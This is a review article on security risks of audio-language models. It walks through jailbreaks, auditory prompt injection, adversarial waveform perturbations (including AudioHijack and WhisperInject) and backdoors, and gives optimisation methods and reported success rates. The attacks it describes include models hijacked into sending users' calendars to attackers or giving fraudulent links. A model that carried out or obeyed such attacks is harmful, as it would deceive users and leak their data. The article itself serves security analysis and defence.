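# Underexplored Security Risks of Audio-Language Models

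## What audio-language models are and how they can be attacked

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input, with or without text, and replies in text or speech. People use these models to hold spoken conversations, summarise recorded meetings and identify music or background noises. If a developer connects the model to other software, it can also search the web, send an email or change a calendar on a spoken request. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through voice conversation, dictation and similar features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers are also building the models into smart homes, cars and robots. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this trend from a security perspective.

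An attacker may use sound to make an audio-language model do something its user or developer does not want. Part of this risk comes from the language model, which people can mislead with typed or spoken words. The rest comes from the audio, because a recording carries much more than words, a microphone picks up anyone within range, and a person listening to a recording cannot tell how a model will interpret it. The system's design determines how much of the sound reaches the language model.

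### One request through two kinds of system

Suppose a woman in her kitchen tells a voice assistant, "Move my dentist appointment to Friday. No, actually, cancel it." She sounds annoyed, the radio is on, and her son is talking in the next room.

A cascaded system first transcribes the speech and then gives only the transcript to a language model. The transcript contains the speech recogniser's best guess at her words, perhaps with a few from the radio mixed in. It leaves out her annoyance, the pause before "No" and the sound of her voice, which might have shown that she, not her son, was speaking. The language model infers from the text that the second sentence overrides the first, and writes a reply and a command for the calendar. A third model turns the reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now describes its answers as slow and stilted, with information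 lost between models.

The cascade has some security advantages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, note that intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, as long as someone can observe the stages. A developer can also run any text filter on the transcript, and an attacker can influence the language model only by getting words through the recogniser. This makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since researchers were fooling speech recognisers with doctored recordings before audio-language models existed.

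An end-to-end model feeds numerical features of the sound itself to the language model, with no transcript in between. An audio encoder first turns the waveform of the woman's request into a series of lists of numbers, each covering a short stretch of the recording. Her annoyance, the pause, the radio and the boy's voice can all leave traces in those numbers alongside the words. A connecting component, which *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the alignment projector, then converts the lists into the form the language model uses for text. The language model processes the sound together with any written instructions and generates its answer.

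The encoder's training determines what it discards, and nobody can tell what that is by reading its numerical output the way they would read a transcript. Any paralinguistic cue (anything in a voice other than the words, such as emotion, accent, pitch or age) or non-speech sound may therefore change the model's answer.

OpenAI brought this design to the general public in 2024 with GPT-4o. A single neural network processes text, images and audio, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*. The model answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average. The voice mode built on such models still waited for the user to stop talking, and it could treat a short pause or background noise as the end of a turn. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so the conversation doesn't have to proceed in turns. GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that OpenAI launched in July 2026, selects many times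 a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool.

That speed creates a new risk. In the kitchen example, a system that acts early could move the appointment to Friday before the woman says "No". Xu and colleagues use "commitment boundary" for the point at which a revisable interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to execute. In a system that processes speech as it arrives, that point may come before the end of the sentence.

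Current products combine elements of the two designs. GPT-Live conducts the conversation but delegates searches and harder reasoning to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's paying users in October 2026 and outside developers, who can choose the model that handles delegated work, in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). OpenAI did not specify at launch what form a delegated request takes. If it is text, a filter could check it before it reaches the second model, but the filter could check only the voice model's interpretation of the sound.

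Plain cascades also still exist. Wang and colleagues describe one called ASTA, which runs speech recognition and a small language model on a local device and routes some requests to the cloud.

### Three ways of joining sound to text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each. Sound must be converted into a compatible form. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 end-to-end models by how they do this.

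Three of the 13, SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, use audio tokens. These models round off the encoder's features to a fixed set of codes, much as a paint shop matches any colour to the nearest one on its chart. If *e*ₜ is the feature list for moment *t* and *c*ₖ is entry number *k* in the set, the token is

*z*ₜ = arg minₖ ‖*e*ₜ − *c*ₖ‖,

that is, the number of the entry closest to the feature. Engineers enlarge the language model's vocabulary so that it can process these codes in sequence with words. The size of the set limits how much detail survives. SpeechGPT has 1,000 audio tokens, while GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each.

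Nine models skip the rounding and use continuous features. An adapter, often a small neural network, maps the encoder's output directly into the text embedding space, which can preserve fine differences between sounds. These models include Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Google's Gemma 3n, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The remaining model, Kimi-Audio, combines audio tokens with continuous features.

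Luo and colleagues describe a security trade-off between rounding audio features into tokens, which may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, and keeping the features continuous, which preserves those cues but gives an attacker more to manipulate. Measurements by Chen and colleagues support this only in part. They attacked 13 models with small computed changes to recordings and got the behaviour they wanted in more than 90% of attempts on average on every model except SpeechGPT, whether or not the model used tokens. On SpeechGPT, the success rate was between 15% and 42%, depending on the behaviour, and they attribute the lower rate to its small set of tokens.

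If they are right, rounding does little to protect a model unless it is coarse. But this is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its codes. Coarse rounding also loses some of the detail that engineers abandoned transcripts to keep.

Most of those 13 models predate 2026. Newer open models include MiniCPM-o 4.5 and PersonaPlex, two full-duplex models that appear in the *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running such models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni combines speech with built-in web search and function calls. Commercial models include OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. Google introduced the latter in September, and *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) describes it as one of the company's most advanced models for live dialogue. OpenAI's launch announcement and safety documentation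 do not explain how GPT-Live joins sound to text, so outsiders cannot easily tell which findings about open models should carry over to it.

### Who attacks, through what, and for what

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. A success rate means little without one, because an attack that works nine times in ten may depend on access that no real attacker would have.

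The attacker may be the user, who controls all of the model's input, including speech, accompanying recordings and typed text. A third party has much less control. In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, the third party can alter a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. Such recordings can reach a model when users upload podcasts and songs, when a participant in an online meeting contributes their own audio stream, or when software agents automatically fetch media from web pages and messages, as some do.

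Third parties can also speak near a microphone. Picking up a sentence correctly does not establish who said it, whether the speaker was addressing the device, or whether that person may give it orders. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate matters, which they call source, intended address and authority. Telephone service exposes a model to still more people, because a model that answers a public number takes input from whoever dials it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, advertises support for telephony.

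The supplier is a third possible attacker. Suppliers include the company whose name is on the model, as well as anyone who contributes training data, publishes a modified copy of an open model, or compresses it to fit on a small device. Wang and colleagues point out that the version running on a device can differ from the original model and can keep changing as it adapts to its owner. Each of these steps gives another person a chance to tamper with the model.

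An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their access to the sound. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how a change in the input will shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Companies often narrow this gap by publishing an open model closely related to the one they sell. An attacker can build the attack on the open model and then try it on the product. Researchers call it transfer when the attack also works on the product.

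In most of the research, the attacker aims to obtain harmful content that the model was trained to refuse, trigger an unauthorised action, cause an outage, or extract private information. One attack may serve several of these aims. Chen and colleagues made models reject ordinary requests or act as if they could not process audio, which to the user amounts to an outage. They also made agents misuse their tools, for instance by emailing out calendar entries, which is both an unauthorised action and a leak of private information. Their other targets, such as false facts and links to fraudulent sites, are meant to deceive the user and fit the four aims less well. Many of these outputs would not break any content rule, so a filter that looks only for dangerous or offensive material could let them through.

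### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, someone who wants to break into a neighbour's house asks a voice assistant how to defeat the lock, is refused, and keeps changing how they ask until the assistant explains. Because the user is the attacker, the attack doesn't have to be hidden from anyone in the room.

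Auditory prompt injection is an attack in which a third party hides instructions in audio that another person's model will process. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a podcast, and the assistant follows an instruction in the recording to forward the user's emails. The attack is possible because audio can be the user's command, as in a voice conversation, or material to examine, as in the analysis of a recording. In many requests it is both, and the model cannot reliably tell commands from material. Terminology varies, and Chen and colleagues count jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call the third-party kind "indirect".

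An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make the model respond as an attacker wants. For example, a perturbed voicemail from a plumber could sound normal apart from what might be a slight echo. The recipient hears the plumber confirm for Tuesday, but the model that summarises his messages reports a cancellation.

Attacks of this sort began with speech recognisers and sound classifiers, where the attacker controlled the whole input and only needed to change the model's output from one label to another. An attacker targeting an audio-language model has to steer an open-ended reply, and a third party has to do so without knowing what the user will ask.

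A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker trains into a model so that it misbehaves only when a trigger is present. For example, a shop might download a free model with a backdoor to answer its phone, test it for a week and find nothing wrong. Months later, a caller could play a particular chime that makes the model approve a refund it should have refused.

These categories overlap. Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is, but both can use adversarial perturbations as a technique. Backdoors differ from the other attacks because the attacker plants them before the model reaches its users.

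### When a threat counts as explored in depth

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A high rate shows that an attack is possible under the conditions of the experiment. Four checks show whether the evidence supports more than that, and they apply to every threat, from altered waveforms to leaked voices.

First, a separate team has to replicate the effect. Success rates in this field depend heavily on the choice of models, test requests and scoring method. Chen and colleagues scored their trials on SpeechGPT in two ways. The attack succeeded in 23% to 57% of cases when scored by exact match with the intended wording, and in 15% to 42% when other language models judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. If two teams tested the same attack but each used a different one of these measures, their results would seem to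 disagree.

The next check is whether anyone has tested the attack on current commercial systems, which can include safeguards that are absent when researchers test the model weights alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, describes safeguards that check incoming and outgoing content during a conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call.

Companies test their own products, but outsiders can seldom assess the results. OpenAI's red teamers, people hired to attack a system before release, tried impersonation and "audio-specific perturbations" on GPT-Live with the system-level safeguards switched off. The company concluded that its mitigations were robust but published no figures for this part. Chen and colleagues tested three commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure, and their attacks transferred with mixed success. All three agents are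 closely related to open models, so the result does not show whether the attacks would work on GPT-Live or Gemini Live, which were not tested.

The third check is testing in real rooms. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. The room adds echo and noise, and the equipment cuts off some frequencies. A file sent directly to a model avoids these distortions. Chen and colleagues sent their recordings directly to the commercial agents, which suits attacks delivered by upload but doesn't show how well the recordings would work if played from a television across the room. This is especially uncertain because the researchers disguised their changes as reverberation, and a real room adds its own.

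Finally, tests of a defence need to include adaptive attacks, which are redesigned by someone who knows which defence is in place. A defence that stops only existing attacks may fail once the attacker learns of it. The best detector that Chen and colleagues built compares how much the model attends to the recording with how much it attends to the user's request, and it caught 93% of the altered recordings. When they changed the attack to draw less of the model's attention and evade the detector, the detector caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Because a system can block every attack by refusing every request, the same tests should also report the benign refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

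## Small changes to the waveform that change the answer

A ten-second voicemail, sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list of 160,000 numbers. An adversarial perturbation slightly raises some and lowers others. Random changes of that size would usually add only a faint hiss, so the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

### How an attacker calculates the change

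Call the original recording *x*, the change *d*, the model *M* and the text the attacker wants *t*. The attacker tries to find the *d* that solves

minimise *L*(*M*(*x* + *d*), *t*), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample *i*.

The loss *L* measures how far the model is from producing *t*. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to *t*, so it is large when *t* is unlikely and approaches zero as *t* becomes certain. The limit ε keeps each number from changing much. Without it, the attacker could replace the voicemail with a different message.

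An attacker with the weights finds *d* in small steps. They run the model on the recording and compute the gradient, which shows how a slight increase in each of the 160,000 numbers would change the loss. They then move every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat, leaving the model unchanged. Altering one number barely affects the reply, but the effects of 160,000 coordinated alterations add up.

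In a jailbreak, *t* is often just the opening of a cooperative answer, because a language model that has started to comply tends to continue.

Typed text doesn't allow this kind of gradual adjustment. An attacker can't change a word by one per cent, and instead has to swap whole tokens and test many candidates at each step. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, argue that this makes models more vulnerable to attacks on continuous signals such as sound. But Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, found that, on four open models, altering only the sound was consistently weaker than adding computed text. They suspect that the audio encoder dampens much of the change.

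Researchers expected audio tokens to obstruct the gradient calculation. When a model rounds each feature to the nearest code, a slight change in the sound usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction for changing the waveform. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) got around this by first searching for a sequence of tokens that would produce the desired answer, then adjusting the waveform until the encoder's features fell nearest to those tokens. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the change.

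Rounding may still make attacks less successful. Kang and colleagues raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 60% on SpeechGPT, which uses audio tokens, and from 2% to 88% on Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous features. They attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its extensive training on user conversations, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to its small set of tokens. Deciding between these explanations would require training models that differ only in the size of their token sets.

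### Why a good decibel figure can mislead

Researchers often describe how quiet a change is by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the original recording with that of the change:

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of recording ÷ power of change).

A higher ratio of the recording's power to the change's power means a quieter change. At 20 decibels (dB), the change has 1/100 of the recording's power, and each further 10 dB divides that by ten.

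But the ratio is an average over the whole recording. Suppose an attacker alters the ten-second voicemail at 30 dB and puts all of the change in one tenth of a second. The change is then concentrated in a hundredth of the recording, so its power there is 100 × 1/1000, or a tenth, of the speech's average power. If it falls in a pause between sentences, the recipient will probably hear a click or a buzz. The same energy spread beneath loud speech might go unnoticed. The ratio also doesn't account for frequency, although people hear some frequencies much better than others.

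*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) cites earlier listening research which found that signal-to-noise ratio matches human judgments poorly. Any claim that people will not notice a change therefore needs to be tested on listeners, which few studies do.

### From speech recognisers to language models

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker could make a speech recogniser transcribe almost any recording as any chosen phrase. The best earlier attack worked only for phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcripts for each, and got Mozilla's DeepSpeech to produce all 1,000 exactly. They also made it transcribe classical music as sentences and leave speech out of the transcript.

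The changes were on average 31 dB quieter than the recordings, which the researchers liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. This figure compares the loudest points of the change and the recording, so it isn't the signal-to-noise ratio described above. The attack was white-box, and the researchers sent the files directly to the recogniser.

Peri and colleagues, at Amazon, brought the method to audio-language models in 2024. They built their own models by joining an audio encoder to one of two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud. The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally handled safely, at average signal-to-noise ratios of 62 to 68 dB, meaning that the change had less than a millionth of the recording's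 power. Random noise, tried three times on each question, succeeded at most 7% of the time, so nearly all of the effect comes from the calculated pattern.

To make their attack less noticeable, Kang and colleagues left the speech intact and added a short sound after it, computed to resemble a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. They describe the results as indistinguishable from natural sounds, but their scores don't quite support this. Their stealth measure averages a noise ratio, a comparison of the two sounds' frequency patterns and human ratings. Unmodified speech scores 1.0 and the attack scored about 0.7. A listener who accepts the car horn as real could still wonder why it follows the question.

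Their results also show why a baseline matters. The attack got harmful answers from a third model, Llama-Omni, for 75% of requests, but the model answered 52% without the attack, when a synthetic voice simply read the requests aloud.

### A harmful answer to a question about the weather

In these early jailbreaks, the recording still contained the harmful request. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes WhisperInject, an attack that removes it. A person who plays the recording hears "How's the weather today?", but the model replies with, for example, instructions for a crime.

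The attack first searches for a harmful answer that the model can be pushed into giving when it receives the harmful request as speech. It then uses that answer as the target *t* and computes a change to the weather question that makes the model produce it. The researchers expected a model's own words to be easier to elicit than words from another source, and a comparison on two models supports this. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the attack succeeded for 87% of requests with the model's own harmful answers and for 65% with answers from an outside model. On Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, the figures were 70% and 17%. The researchers did not control for answer length, which may explain part of the gap.

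Across five open models and 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, the average success rate was 46%, 59% or 75%, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers. On 23 requests from another set, the three averages ranged from 71% to 81%. People who read a sample of the answers from the second set rated 78% of them harmful.

The researchers also ran a listening test in which five people each heard 66 altered clips without being told what they contained. The listeners identified the words correctly all 330 times. This shows that the spoken message survives, but not that the clips sound normal. The researchers acknowledge that listeners may have learned the answers because the clips contained only two phrases, and that the distortion may be noticeable. The attack could change each number in the waveform by up to a fifth of the maximum possible value, ten times the limit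 that Ziv and colleagues set. The clips averaged about 0.7 on an automatic measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1.

A user attempting a jailbreak doesn't need the clip to sound harmless to themselves. The harmless wording would be more useful against a filter that reads a transcript of the input, because the transcript would contain only a question about the weather. The researchers did not check whether a separate speech recogniser transcribes the clips correctly, or whether a filter on the model's output would catch the harmful answer.

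They did test what happens when ordinary software processes the file before it reaches the model. The table gives the share of the 23 requests for which the attack succeeded, so each request accounts for about four percentage points.

| Processing after the attack | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 87% | 78% |
| AAC compression (128 kbps) | 57% | 65% | 70% |
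| MP3 compression (128 kbps) | 70% | 26% | 35% |
| Reduction to 8,000 samples a second | 43% | 13% | 17% |

Reducing the audio to 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional telephone line, weakened the attack the most. The researchers did not account for any of this processing when they computed the changes, so an attacker who planned for it might do better.

A model that withstands one search for an attack may still be vulnerable to another. When the researchers loosened the limit ε in attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the success rate fell from 87% to 65%, then rose to 83% when they loosened it again. A looser limit permits every change that a tighter one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. The drop must come from the search, which does not always find the best change, or from noise in the scoring.

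### Changing the sound and the text together

A user who attacks a model can often type as well as speak, so Krishnan and colleagues computed a sound and a string of text together. They used eight harmful requests to find each pair, then tried it on 480 others. The combination succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as either part alone.

The largest multiples need careful reading, since a twentyfold gain is possible only if the weaker attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. On Qwen2-Audio, computed text alone already worked on 91% of requests, so altered sound could add little. Google's Gemma 3n shows the effect of combining them more clearly. Computed text alone succeeded on only 3% of requests and altered sound alone did little, but some combinations broke the model's refusals much more often. These strong results appeared only when the underlying sound was music.

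A developer who tests typed and spoken attacks separately could therefore approve a model that fails when it receives both. Computing the text first and the sound afterwards took between a sixth and a quarter of the time needed to compute them together. It lowered the attack's success rate by about ten percentage points on average, so the two parts seem to work fairly independently.

The researchers had to choose models whose audio processing allowed them to compute gradients back to the waveform, so their results may not apply to models that block this calculation. The attack is also of little use to a third party who can alter a recording but can't type into the user's conversation.

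### One change for many recordings

The attacks on single recordings require a new calculation each time. A universal perturbation is one change that works when an attacker adds it to many different recordings, including ones that played no part in the calculation. To find it, the attacker minimises the average loss over a collection of recordings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

minimise (1/*n*) Σₖ *L*(*M*(*x*ₖ + *d*), *t*), subject to the same limit on *d*.

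The averaging is important because a change that Peri and colleagues computed for one spoken question did no better than random noise when they added it to another.

Ziv and colleagues built a universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio without using its language model. They ran a recording of a synthetic voice speaking a command, *y*, through the audio encoder, *E*, and looked for a change, *d*, that would give other recordings, *x*ₖ, nearly the same features. To find it, they minimized the distance between *E*(*x*ₖ + *d*) and *E*(*y*) instead of the loss on the model's answer. The language model then receives features that resemble the command, whatever the person in the recording said.

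They tested three commands on 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections, none of which they had used in the calculation. The model wrote out the exact command in 93% of cases for "Unlock the door" and 92% for "I will delete your data". It wrote the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" in 73% of cases, counting spellings such as "quinn". Random noise never worked. The model had no lock to control, so the results show that it mistook the recordings for commands, but not that it would have acted on them.

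This approach takes less computation because the attacker can leave out the much larger language model. It also weakens the assumption that a company is safe if it keeps its language model secret, since many developers reuse open encoders, such as OpenAI's Whisper, that an attacker can download. However, Ziv and colleagues tested only one complete model, so they did not show that one perturbation would work on several products with the same encoder. They judged the change to be subtle based on its size and on images of the sound's frequencies.

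In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also found the encoder to be the weakest point, this time in VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. They altered only the soundtrack and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Changes aimed at the encoder's output succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for changes aimed directly at the final answer with the same amount of optimisation. Combining all their methods raised the success rate to 96%, and the model was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

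These changes were probably easy to hear. The encoder attack scored about −2 dB on a variant of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the change had roughly one and a half times the power of the original sound. Hussain and colleagues still describe the distortion as low, mainly because of a measure that compares images of the two sounds. The weakness also may not be general. Their attack reduced the similarity between the original and altered features to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder but only to 0.93 on Qwen 3 Omni's, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction as before.

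### Does an attack on one model work on another?

In almost all of these results, the attackers had the weights of the model, or at least of its encoder. The makers of GPT-Live and Gemini Live don't publish their weights. If perturbations don't transfer between models, they pose little risk to most people who talk to a commercial assistant.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. When Peri and colleagues reused changes from one of their models on another, success ranged from 0% to 19.5%, compared with more than 90% on the original model. The 19.5% came from reusing changes between two versions of the same Mistral-based model. On SpeechGPT, which another team had built, the reused changes succeeded in 6% to 10% of cases. Random noise, again with three tries, succeeded in 20% to 22%.

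Hussain and colleagues also report poor transfer, with success rates below 5% when they applied changes made for VideoLLaMA2 to two Qwen models. But they ran this test with the attack on the final answer, which had worked only 10% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself. They found that their much stronger encoder attack shifted features less in other encoders, but did not report how often the other models then gave wrong answers.

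Kang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on SpeechGPT rarely worked against GPT-4o's speech interface. They report nearly perfect success there with a different method, which used a language model to reword each request repeatedly and a synthetic voice to read it out. *Now You Hear Me* (2026), which tested GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, likewise concludes that wording and manner of speaking transfer better than direct changes to the waveform. Krishnan and colleagues tried the simpler method of adding silence or random noise to handwritten jailbreaks, which helped against Qwen2-Audio but had no effect on Gemini.

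An attack is more likely to transfer between closely related systems. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports an attack that made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase every time, even after the researchers changed the developer's instructions and told the model to ignore background noise. A company that builds a product on an open model and only rewrites its instructions should therefore expect attacks on the open model to work on the product too. Chen and colleagues used instructions hidden in recordings to manipulate commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, which were also closely related to open models.

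Poor transfer may not be permanent. Peri et al. and Hussain et al. computed each change on one model and reused it on others without adapting it. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes work by Kim et al. that linked transfer between audio models to noise sensitivity and used this link to make changes that transferred better. Whether such methods would work on current commercial voice models is unknown. The objection about poor transfer is strongest for a product that shares neither its encoder nor its language model with any public system.

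## Instructions hidden in recordings the user plays to the model

Someone who hides an instruction in a podcast controls the audio but not what the listener asks the model, whereas a user attempting a jailbreak chooses both. The hidden instruction therefore has to work whether the listener asks for a summary, a translation or the name of the theme tune. The listener may also play the episode aloud, so the instruction can't sound like an instruction.

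This attacker has an easier task in one respect, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection against requests for ordinary assistant work, such as sending an email or searching the web.

### Why a recording can pass for an order

An audio-language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recording as one sequence and generates a reply from all of them. Markers may show where each part begins, but the model has only learned from examples how to use them, and no fixed rule stops it from acting on words in the recording. A music player, by contrast, keeps the commands it runs separate from the files it plays, so it plays lyrics that contain commands without acting on them.

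Some training examples teach models to follow spoken instructions. *LLaSO* (2025), a research framework for speech-language models, includes examples in which one audio stream contains both an instruction and the material it applies to. The accompanying text tells the model to do what the speaker asks. A voice assistant needs this skill, but when a user says "Translate this" and then plays a message from someone else, it also has to work out which voice to obey.

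Current models give text more weight than speech. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four leading models in eight languages with speech and text that contradicted each other. The models tended to follow the text, even when explicitly told to follow the audio. Retraining only the component that connects sound to the language model strengthened this preference, while lightly retraining the language model weakened it. The preference therefore seems to depend more on the language model than on how well the sound reaches it.

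The same preference offers some protection against injected instructions. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, hid unwanted tool requests in documents and gave each document to a model either as text or as a synthetic voice recording. GPT-Audio-Mini called the attacker's tool in 27.3% of trials with text and 1.3% with speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. Both models still answered more than 90% of the comprehension tests correctly when the document was spoken, so they had understood the words.

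Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training in which nearly all instructions are typed. They tested this with images, which show a similar gap. After they trained three models to follow harmless instructions shown in images, injected instructions in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They did not repeat the experiment with speech, but a company that trains its model to obey spoken commands may also be making it more vulnerable to injected spoken instructions.

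If an attacker simply speaks a command in a recording, the model may ignore it, and the user can hear it. An adversarial perturbation can avoid both problems.

### A sound that makes the model instruct itself

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They attacked the open models LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts images and sound. Earlier work on prompt injection had focused on chatbots that could fetch web pages or read email. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot with no outside connections is also exposed, because its user can introduce the attack. Someone who receives a malicious audio clip by email and asks a chatbot about it unknowingly delivers the attacker's instruction.

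Two simpler methods failed. PandaGPT did not respond to commands spoken in the recording. The researchers also could not alter a recording so that its features matched those of a typed command, partly because the encoder compressed each recording into a list of numbers no longer than the one the language model uses for a single token.

The researchers succeeded by computing a change to the recording that made the model's reply contain text of the attacker's choice. One altered clip made PandaGPT show the user a phishing message. In a second version, which they call dialog poisoning, the chosen text was an instruction. A chatbot processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, each time it replies, so the altered clip had to control only the first reply. Once PandaGPT's first answer contained a commitment to mention Italy, its later answers mentioned Italy as well.

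The researchers gave examples but no success rates. They didn't limit how much they changed the sounds, and the user could read the planted instruction in the first reply. They tested the sounds with a request to describe them, so the examples don't show how well the attack would work if the user asked an unexpected question.

### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced AudioHijack, an attack meant to work even when the user asks an unexpected question and is listening to the recording. They describe Bagdasaryan and colleagues' study as the only earlier one of this threat, although in July 2025 *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* had considered a stranger playing noise at another person's assistant. AudioHijack also works by planting text in the model's own reply, which the model may then treat as something the user wants.

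The user's request and the recording compete for influence over the model's reply. As a language model generates each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes. When AudioHijack succeeded, the altered recording received a large share of the attention, but when it failed on an unfamiliar request, attention had shifted to the request.

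Chen and colleagues responded by computing each change against many sample requests and adding a penalty for changes that drew too little of the model's attention to the recording. In tests on Voxtral-Mini, recordings computed for a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, succeeded 18% to 65% of the time on other requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings computed for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time. The attention penalty raised success rates by up to 33 percentage points when the attacker had used one pair, but by at most 14 when they had used many. An attacker who can guess the range of requests people make therefore needs the penalty much less.

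The researchers tried to make a model claim that it could not process audio, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, give the user a fraudulent link, adopt a different persona or misuse a tool. For the five behaviours that involve no tools, they chose ten target replies and tested each on 13 open models with 100 requests not used in the calculation.

The success rate for these five, averaged over the models, ranged from 84% to 94%. For tool misuse, which only three of the models could attempt, it ranged from 79% to 96%, the range the researchers report as their main result. SpeechGPT, with its small set of audio tokens, was the one clear exception, but even its lower rates could be enough for someone who can distribute many recordings.

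The 13,000 trials without tools used far fewer recordings, because the researchers altered only one for each combination of model and target reply and paired it with the 100 requests. The results are therefore strong evidence that a successful recording works whatever the user asks, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker could make an arbitrary recording work. Results varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones, and success declined slightly when the spoken requests were long. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

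### Would the user notice?

AudioHijack reshapes the recording so that the change resembles room echo. The researchers measured better sound quality with this method than with adding a computed signal to the recording. Altered speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 dB, compared with 22 dB for the better of two additive methods, and scored 3.2 instead of 2.2 on an automatic measure of speech quality whose maximum is about 4.5.

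Those figures don't measure the whole change to the recording. For AudioHijack, the researchers added ordinary reverberation to the original before comparing it with the altered recording. The score therefore measures how closely the attack resembles a normal echo, but not whether a listener would find it odd for a studio podcast to suddenly have one. No people took part in the experiments. CyberInsider's headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, goes further than the evidence, since the user hears the altered recording and could notice the echo.

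Chen and colleagues made recordings for Gemma 3n, the smallest of the 13 models, with two data-centre graphics processors, which are not unusual equipment for a research laboratory. A one-minute clip took 32 minutes to make and a ten-minute clip took 107 minutes. They altered only a short passage and tried to make the model claim that the audio was unusable, one of the simpler behaviours. The success rate fell from 97% in the one-minute clip to 58% in the ten-minute clip, which contained much more unaltered sound. Doubling the length of the altered passage raised the rate to 89%.

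An attacker does this work once for each recording and target model. If thousands of people ask the same assistant about a popular episode, one altered file can reach all of them.

### From a hijacked reply to an action

A model that produces the attacker's words has not necessarily done anything. Chen and colleagues gave three models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, tools to search the web, download files, list calendar entries and send email. They then scored each attack as a product of three rates:

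success = *P*(tool call) × *P*(correct syntax, given a call) × *P*(correct execution, given correct syntax).

The hardest task had two steps, because the model had to retrieve the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. For Voxtral-Mini, the score was

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59.

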